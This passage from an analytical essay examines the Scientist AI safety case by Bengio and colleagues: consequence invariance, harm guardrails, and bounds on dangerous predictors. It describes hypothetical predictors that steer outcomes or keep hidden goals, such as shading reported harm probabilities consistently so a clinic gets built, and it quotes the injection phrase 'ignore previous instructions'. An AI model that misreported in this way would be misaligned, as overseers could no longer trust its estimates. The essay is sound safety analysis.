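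But no part of this loop acts to keep mobile clinics. If fuel becomes expensive and only half the funded mobile clinics succeed, the next model will score them at 0.50 and the committee will stop funding them. If the first model had happened to favour permanent clinics, those would have become dominant instead. The loop has preserved a preference that arose by chance, and it fails the working test for promoting mobile clinics.

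Even an incentive to influence future rounds doesn't guarantee a goal, since most of Krueger and colleagues' learners ignored theirs under ordinary training.

Some ordinary businesses pass the test at this boundary. A company that redesigns its kettle every year in response to sales figures is part of a system that pursues sales, even if no single kettle adapts. That seems right, and the company's managers would probably agree. A kettle whose design never changes does not pass the test, and the objection would be much stronger if it did.

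## What the Scientist AI safety case claims at each boundary

LawZero's claim that the Scientist AI has no goals concerns several objects. The safety case by Bengio and colleagues starts from an ideal set of probabilities that no computer could calculate exactly. Training produces a network, Q, that approximates them. A scaffold puts questions to Q, checks what each answer might cause, and releases or withholds the answer. Bengio and colleagues prove a result about the ideal probabilities, impose requirements on the training and the scaffold, and argue that the trained network is unlikely to be dangerous.

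### The ideal and the network

The ideal is a Bayesian posterior. Its prior gives some weight to every causal model of the world and more weight to models with short descriptions. The training data then shift weight towards the models that explain them best. Once the prior and the data are fixed, they determine the probability that the clinic opens, which leaves no room for a goal to influence it. The posterior can give weight to theories about scheming people without scheming itself, just as a chess network can represent a beginner's aim without having that aim.

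The claim that the posterior has no goals is easy to accept, but nobody can run the posterior. LawZero can only run Q. Q's answers depend on trained weights both when the network gives them directly and when it averages over intermediate statements that the Explainer proposes.

The Explainer also helps train Q. If the data record that a newspaper called a bridge safe, the Explainer has to propose "the bridge is safe" as a possible reason for the report. Q then gets feedback on how well this hypothesis explains the report, which is supposed to help it learn about facts that nobody has labelled true or false.

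Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough training, Q comes arbitrarily close to the posterior on nearly all the questions people ask it. From this they derive a property called epistemic caution, which means that Q rarely gives a confident answer that the posterior doesn't support. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, Q would violate this property if it returned more than 0.95 for a statement whose posterior probability was below 0.90. The derivation takes only a few lines because the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) writes that such a system might not reveal everything it knows, but people could trust it when it was confident.

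### Consequence invariance

An accurate predictor could still have a hidden goal. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazil footballer who wants to predict how his team will do at the World Cup. He can forecast a defeat and then play badly to make the forecast come true. Consequence invariance is meant to ensure that training never rewards a predictor for this kind of influence.

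The informal version of the requirement forbids any training signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor for the effects of its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning from users' reactions and choosing between saved versions of the network by how accurate their forecasts proved after release. Bengio adds that training must also exclude anticipated influence, since a network could model how engineers would react to its forecasts and learn to bias those forecasts in ways that reduced its future errors.

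To do this, Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers split the training objective into a part about explaining the past and a part about predicting the future. The second part can use the explanations the first learned but can't change them. The prospect of making the future easier to predict therefore couldn't lead Q to adopt a theory. Bengio and colleagues haven't yet worked out whether this construction satisfies the formal version of their requirement.

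The formal version uses symmetry. Suppose the health service will toss a fair coin next year to decide which of two similar towns gets a clinic. The northern town gets it on heads and the southern town on tails. We can pair each possible world in which the coin lands heads with one in which it lands tails, and swap them. The swap is a permitted shuffle if it doesn't change the past or any prior probabilities. A predictor is consequence-invariant if no permitted shuffle changes its answers, once we relabel the questions to match. A consequence-invariant predictor would therefore have to give both towns the same probability of getting the clinic.

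The proof that the posterior has this property is short. The posterior probability of y given x is

P(y | x) = P₀(x, y and the data) / P₀(x and the data),

where P₀ is the prior. A permitted shuffle doesn't change the data, because they are in the past, and it doesn't change the prior probability of anything. The top and bottom of the fraction therefore stay the same, and so does the answer.

The proof doesn't extend to Q. A trained network makes errors, and it may overrate the northern clinic more than the southern one. Bengio and colleagues expect that an untrained network will almost certainly violate the condition. A network that always returns 0.5 satisfies it but is useless. They therefore impose the condition on the training process instead. Training must be as likely to turn one network into another as it is to turn the first network's mirror image into the second's. A bias towards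 the northern town can still arise by accident, but training mustn't favour it over a bias towards the southern town.

The Scientist AI safety case calls this a strong requirement that is hard to check from a system's behaviour. It also claims that the requirement holds automatically if developers weight the training questions symmetrically, but this is doubtful for ordinary networks. The weighting controls the training objective, while the requirement also covers how the network changes at each step. If "heads" is a more common word than "tails" in the data, a network may learn about it faster, and two mirror-image networks would then develop differently.

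The formal link between the two versions is also incomplete. Bengio and colleagues argue that an objective must break the symmetry if it rewards a predictor for bringing about one of two equally likely futures rather than the other, but they leave the exact relationship for future work.

### A random walk that follows its forecast

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the symmetry with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time along a numbered line. Before each step, Q outputs a probability that the marker will go right. If this probability is between 1/4 and 3/4, the marker then goes right with exactly that probability. Every forecast in this range therefore becomes correct once Q outputs it, so Q could steer the marker without losing accuracy.

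Suppose Q steers the marker towards 3. It announces 0.75 when the marker is below 3 and 0.25 when it is above. Now reflect the line about zero, so that right becomes left. An invariant predictor has to satisfy

Q(right, at z) = 1 − Q(right, at −z).

The steering predictor announces 0.75 at both −1 and 1. Since it announces 0.75 at −1, consequence invariance would require it to announce 0.25 at 1. No consequence-invariant predictor can push the marker towards 3 from every starting point.

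The predictor can push the marker towards −3 when it is left of zero and towards 3 when it is right of zero, because the two pushes mirror each other. If chance first takes the marker to the right, the predictor will tend to keep it near 3 until the marker happens to cross zero.

A consequence-invariant predictor can also steer the marker towards zero, because reflection leaves zero in place. Suppose Q announces 0.75 when the marker is left of zero, 0.25 when it is right of zero and 0.5 when it is at zero. In the long run, the marker spends about 93% of its time within two steps of zero. Without steering, it would be about eight steps away on average after 100 moves. If someone pushes the marker to 10, the forecasts bring it back. This predictor passes the working test for the goal of keeping the marker near zero, and all of its forecasts are accurate. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that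 their condition doesn't protect against such targets.

The other limit they state is the number of symmetries. Reflection pairs 3 only with −3. In a second example, the marker moves around a ring from a random starting point, and rotating the ring can turn any position into any other, so an invariant predictor can't favour any of them. Protection therefore depends on how many comparable alternatives an outcome has, and on whether people can describe those alternatives in the questions they are able to ask. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but don't analyse it.

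Outcomes that people care about may have few such alternatives. If the clinic has a 0.62 chance of opening, we can't swap "opens" with "doesn't open", because their probabilities differ. We could instead shuffle the chance events that lead to the opening, but it isn't clear which shuffles would reveal a preference for the clinic. The random walk also depends on a modelling choice, since the reflection preserves the prior only because Bengio and colleagues assume that all possible deployed forecasts are equally likely beforehand.

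Even where the symmetry is strong, training that meets the requirement could produce a predictor that steers towards 3, as long as it was equally likely to produce one that steers towards −3. Bengio and colleagues therefore need a separate argument that both kinds of predictor are rare.

### A guardrail that considers consequences

Before releasing an answer from Q, the scaffold queries Q for two estimates of the probability of a harmful event H, which the designers define. One estimate assumes the answer is released, and the other assumes nothing is. The scaffold converts each probability p to its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by at least a chosen threshold, the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead.

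In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. Q assigns a 55% probability that they would, and the system estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, answering would raise the log-odds of harm by about 3.7, and the scaffold would withhold the answer if its threshold were lower than that. If the chance of harm were 30% either way, answering would not change the log-odds, and the scaffold would release the answer.

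Measuring increases in risk in log-odds affects which answers the scaffold releases. With a threshold of 0.5, it would withhold an answer that raised the risk from 0.1% to 0.2%, an increase of about 0.7, but release one that raised it from 30% to 40%, an increase of only 0.44. The rule also treats withholding an answer as safe. Bengio and colleagues say that designers would need another rule where withholding a forecast is itself risky, as it might be with a flood warning.

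The guardrailed predictor, which is Q plus this check, is therefore sensitive to consequences by design. Bengio and colleagues see no contradiction, because the check is in the scaffold and anyone who audits the code can read it. LawZero says a system cares about consequences if they influence its outputs in some way. By this very broad definition, the guardrailed predictor cares about H, even though Q isn't supposed to care about anything.

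The guardrailed predictor also passes the working test for the goal of not making H more likely through its answers. If a change in the world makes a harmless question dangerous, its output changes from a number to "noprediction". This goal is very limited, since the guardrailed predictor can only withhold predictions and does nothing about harm from other sources. But users would interact with the guardrailed predictor rather than with Q, so the claim that the product as a whole has no goals is already false in the working sense.

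LawZero's plain-language account blurs this boundary slightly by describing the guardrailed predictor as the part that estimates the risk of harm. In the formal definition, Q makes both estimates, and the guardrailed predictor is the combination that results. This matters because the check is only as good as Q. The same weights provide the answer and the judgement that the answer is safe to release. (Where several forecasts would each prove accurate once published, the scaffold chooses among them, again by criteria that people can audit.)

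### The bound on dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if deploying it with its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H, over the whole series of questions it receives, by more than a set limit compared with never answering. They measure this rise with the ideal posterior, so a hazard that the training data don't reveal doesn't count.

This isn't a definition of having a goal. A predictor that tilts its scores by two points to get clinics funded has a goal in the working sense, but it may be far from dangerous. A predictor that is bad at chemistry could be dangerous without having a goal. The link between danger and goals comes from a separate argument that serious harm usually requires many errors that fit together, and that goal-directed deception would look like this kind of coordination.

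The theorem sorts predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, so that those in a band are about equally far from the posterior overall. It says that, at every step of training,

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band, among randomly initialised networks. C_bad limits how much training can increase the dangerous fraction in each band: at every step, it can be at most C_bad times the fraction among untrained networks in the same band.

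The probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad times R_shell, because the dangerous fraction in each band is at most that product and averaging over the bands can't raise it. If R_shell is one in a billion, a C_bad of 1,000 gives a bound of one in a million, while a C_bad of a billion gives a bound of 1, which provides no information. The bound is useful only if the two factors are small enough, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

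R_shell is particularly hard to measure in the bands that matter most. Almost no random network predicts the world well, so researchers can't just initialise many networks and inspect the ones that predict well. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow bands for dangerous predictors. This search could refute the claim that R_shell is small by finding many of them, but it couldn't prove the claim by finding none.

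The Scientist AI safety case claims that C_bad is small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards the dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if they differed from safe ones in some way that affects learning, such as the size of their gradients. Researchers could look for this by comparing networks with equal loss and checking whether such features predict which ones are dangerous.

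Bengio and colleagues also offer a simpler result that doesn't need C_bad, for readers who doubt the claim about it. If Q eventually comes close enough to the posterior, the guardrailed Q will be about as safe as a guardrailed posterior. This result covers only the end of training, when the network is nearly perfect. Both versions require some claims that nobody has proved.

| Object | Claim | Basis |
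|---|---|---|
| Ideal posterior | Consequence-invariant | Proved, relative to the prior |
| Ideal posterior with guardrail | Stays within the risk limit over a whole deployment | Assumed |
| Prior and dataset | Nobody has engineered them to steer what happens after deployment | Assumed |
| Trained Q | Approaches the posterior with enough computation | Assumed |
| Untrained networks | Dangerous ones are rare in every loss band (small R_shell) | Argued informally |
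| Training process | Contains no signal that depends on consequences | Required of developers |
| Training process | Doesn't greatly increase the dangerous fraction (small C_bad) | Argued informally |
| Scaffold | Makes its choices by explicit, audited criteria | Required of developers |

LawZero writes that Scientist AI training "does not produce a schemer". The theorem supports the weaker claim that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if both factors are small.

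### Ten thousand errors with one cause

Bengio and colleagues illustrate why dangerous predictors should be rare by imagining Q as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harmful event is severe damage to the mental health of 100 initially healthy users. They suppose that this would take 100 critical turns of conversation with each user, and that Q would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns as safe. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

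Bengio and colleagues present this number as an illustration. They chose the error rate arbitrarily, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. Bengio used similar arithmetic about the game of Go in his 2025 talk. If only one move in a hundred is good enough and a game lasts about 100 moves, a random player has a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of playing well throughout. Yet programs learn to win because training rewards winning. So the rarity of a behaviour is reassuring only if nothing in training selects for it, which is why consequence invariance is so important to the argument.

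However, the errors might share a cause. Suppose one predictor in a thousand has a flaw that makes it underrate the risk of anything a sympathetic chatbot says, while the others err independently on 0.9% of turns. Any given error still occurs in about one predictor in a hundred. But about one predictor in a thousand now makes all 10,000 errors, and adding more users or turns would hardly reduce that fraction.

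Such a flaw could arise from how the guardrail calculates harm. The scaffold compares Q's estimates of harm with and without releasing the answer. If the network ignored whether the answer was released, the two estimates would always be equal and the scaffold would release everything, even if the network were accurate on other subjects, including toxins. The network could easily ignore this because releasing a single number seldom changes much, and doing so wouldn't require a plan or a hidden goal.

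One of Bengio and colleagues' replies to the general objection is that R_shell is defined as the actual dangerous fraction, so it already includes predictors whose errors share a cause. This is correct, so the objection doesn't refute the theorem. But it also means that the figure of 10^−20,000 gives us little reason to think R_shell is small.

The Scientist AI safety case also claims that training would penalise shared errors. An optimiser hidden in the weights would either show up in the Explainer's statements, where people could find it, or produce a pattern of errors that increases the loss. The safety case requires training to give real weight to questions about harm, and it suggests including toy cases in which forecasts affect outcomes. A network that ignored the effects of releasing its answers would then do worse.

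That would probably make the flaw less common by the end of training. But a predictor with a higher loss moves to another band, and R_shell is the worst fraction in any band, so the move doesn't necessarily lower the bound. Raising the loss helps more in the appendix's refined version of the theorem, which weights each band by the chance that training is currently in it.

The appendix also shows how much depends on the number of independent errors. In its simplest case, the errors of the predictors in a band point in random directions in a space of d dimensions, and m of these dimensions matter for H. The chance that at least a fraction v of the squared error falls in those m dimensions is at most

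exp(−(d/2) × [v log(v/r) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − r))]), where r = m/d.

Suppose 1% of the dimensions matter, and a predictor is dangerous if those dimensions contain at least 5% of its error. The bound is then roughly 10^(−9,000) with a million dimensions and about 0.13 with 100.

Bengio and colleagues take the number of dimensions to be roughly the number of possible questions, which is enormous. But Q computes all its answers from the same weights, so its errors may vary independently in far fewer ways. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection can collapse if harmful errors line up with the directions in which predictors in a band vary most easily. Whether this happens in real networks is an empirical question.

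### What the theorem leaves out

The guardrail checks each release separately. Suppose its threshold is a 0.1 increase in the log-odds of H, and 50 answers in a row each raise the log-odds by 0.09. The scaffold would release all 50. If the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 4.5, which takes the risk from 0.1% to about 8%. Bengio and colleagues state that a series of individually acceptable releases could be unacceptable in total, so they separately assume that a guardrailed posterior would stay within the overall limit.

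The Scientist AI safety case suggests that designers could divide a fixed risk budget among the releases or keep a running total, but it leaves the details for future work. The scaffold would also need to track what it had already released. Q is stateless, so it could account for earlier answers only if the scaffold included them in its questions.

The guarantee also covers only one predictor, and two that read each other's forecasts might have joint effects that neither would have alone. The theorem doesn't cover users who design questions to exploit Q's errors either. Bengio and colleagues expect some resistance to such questions, because an instruction such as "ignore previous instructions" is represented in the training data only as something that somebody wrote, but Bengio and colleagues don't prove this resistance.

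LawZero's announcement excludes deliberate misuse and one-off honest mistakes from the argument. The toxin example shows that a guardrail can block some misuse, but not that it will block all misuse. If designers leave a type of harm out of H, the guardrail won't check for it. Choosing H well is very difficult. According to Bengio and colleagues, a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

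Agentic scaffolds are the largest omission. Bengio and colleagues define a scaffold broadly enough to include one that uses Q to screen proposals from an untrusted agent. LawZero says it is now working on agentic extensions, so the theorem doesn't cover the systems it hopes to build next.

*AI Safety*, by Qinghua Lu and Bengio, is clearer about the system boundary than most descriptions of the project. It treats the boundary as relative. The system being assured might be a model alone or an agent with its own scaffold and guardrails, and once someone adds a layer of controls, the combination may need assurance at the next level. In the article's example, a scaffold proposes installing a software patch, and the Predictor estimates the chance that the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. Other controls, such as permission checks and independent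 verifiers, supplement these estimates. Because the Predictor is one layer of protection, its lack of goals doesn't establish what the combined system will do.

Users can influence the system again when developers train a successor. Consequence invariance applies to one training run on a fixed dataset. Events after release can't influence that run, but developers may add them as ordinary records to the data for the next one. This seems reasonable, because a forecaster should learn from events. But if a company trains a new Predictor each year and keeps whichever one its customers liked best, the series could come to favour forecasts that please customers, much as the series of clinic models did. Choosing versions this way breaks LawZero's rule, even if every training run follows it.

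### Criticism and evidence so far

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, summarises the Scientist AI as a predictor with no goals, like a weather model that doesn't care what the weather is. The comparison helps explain Q's intended character but is misleading about its circumstances, because a weather forecast has almost no effect on the weather, whereas a forecast about a bank or a clinic may change what it predicts. That possibility makes the formal work on consequence invariance necessary.

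*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the design could give dangerous advice. If someone asks how to cure cancer, the answer might include building an AI agent to do it. A predictor could give this answer without having a goal, since the plan might work. LawZero's response would be that the guardrail could withhold the advice if Q recognised the danger and the designers had included it in H. That protection comes from the scaffold and the accuracy of Q's harm estimates, so Q's lack of goals wouldn't be enough on its own.

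The same critic argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting, because passive data show only correlations. A reader replied that some causal assumptions are easy to obtain, for example that causes usually precede their effects and that people are mostly right when they describe causes. The critic answered that a system relying on human descriptions would be indexing knowledge rather than doing science.

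A stronger reply is that a system can learn from an experiment's results without running the experiment itself. If a health service had assigned builders to towns by lottery, anyone reading the records could see how much difference the builder made. Bengio and colleagues plan to include experimental results in the training data and to train Q on questions about interventions. The critic is right that Q would still depend on the experiments other people choose to run, and that a system that can choose its own may learn faster. Bengio and colleagues respond that a scaffold could search databases and run tools while Q only makes estimates. If a learned component chose the tools, they would want it rewarded for better estimates on the current question, not for effects on the world.

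*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also doubts that LawZero can avoid training on human text, and such training could bring back characters with goals of their own. The training described in the safety case does use human text, but with labels for who said what. The labels work only if Q learns the difference between "someone wrote that the bridge is safe" and "the bridge is safe" in subjects where it has seen few verified facts. Bengio and colleagues treat this as something to test, for instance by checking whether Q gives consistent answers to paraphrases and translations.

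When asked after his 2025 talk which part of the plan would be hardest, Bengio described a related problem, that the statements Q uses to explain its data might drift from their ordinary meanings. He had arguments that this shouldn't happen but couldn't completely rule it out, and he suggested tests that compare Q's use of language with that of a normal language model. Drift would be especially serious for the word "harm", because the guardrail would then screen for something other than what the designers intended, and every answer would look safe by the new standard. According to the safety case, only drift that consistently favours H would be dangerous, and such drift should be rare for the same reasons as other coordinated errors. The objection about shared causes applies here too, because one change of meaning could affect thousands of judgements.

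There is very little evidence from working systems so far. LawZero proposed experiments when it released the safety case in July 2026 but reported no results, and as of October no test of a trained Scientist AI Predictor appears to have been published. One proposal is to fine-tune an existing language model with the Scientist AI objective and labelled data. This would be cheaper than training from scratch and could show whether the method improves honesty. But the theorem assumes that training starts from a random network in which dangerous patterns are rare, whereas a language model has already learned to imitate people with goals.

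The closest recent work, *Latent Coherence* (2026), examines whether frontier language models' direct answers match averages over intermediate statements without any Scientist AI training. It notes that earlier researchers found language models breaking even simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1.

Passing such a test would support the claim that a network can combine evidence sensibly, but it would be little evidence about whether the network has goals. In the example of the clinic's soil, a Predictor that wanted the clinic built could halve its reported probabilities of harm and keep them consistent with each other. It could report a 0.4 chance of harm instead of 0.8 if the soil is contaminated, 0.01 instead of 0.02 if it isn't, and 0.205 instead of 0.41 as its direct answer.
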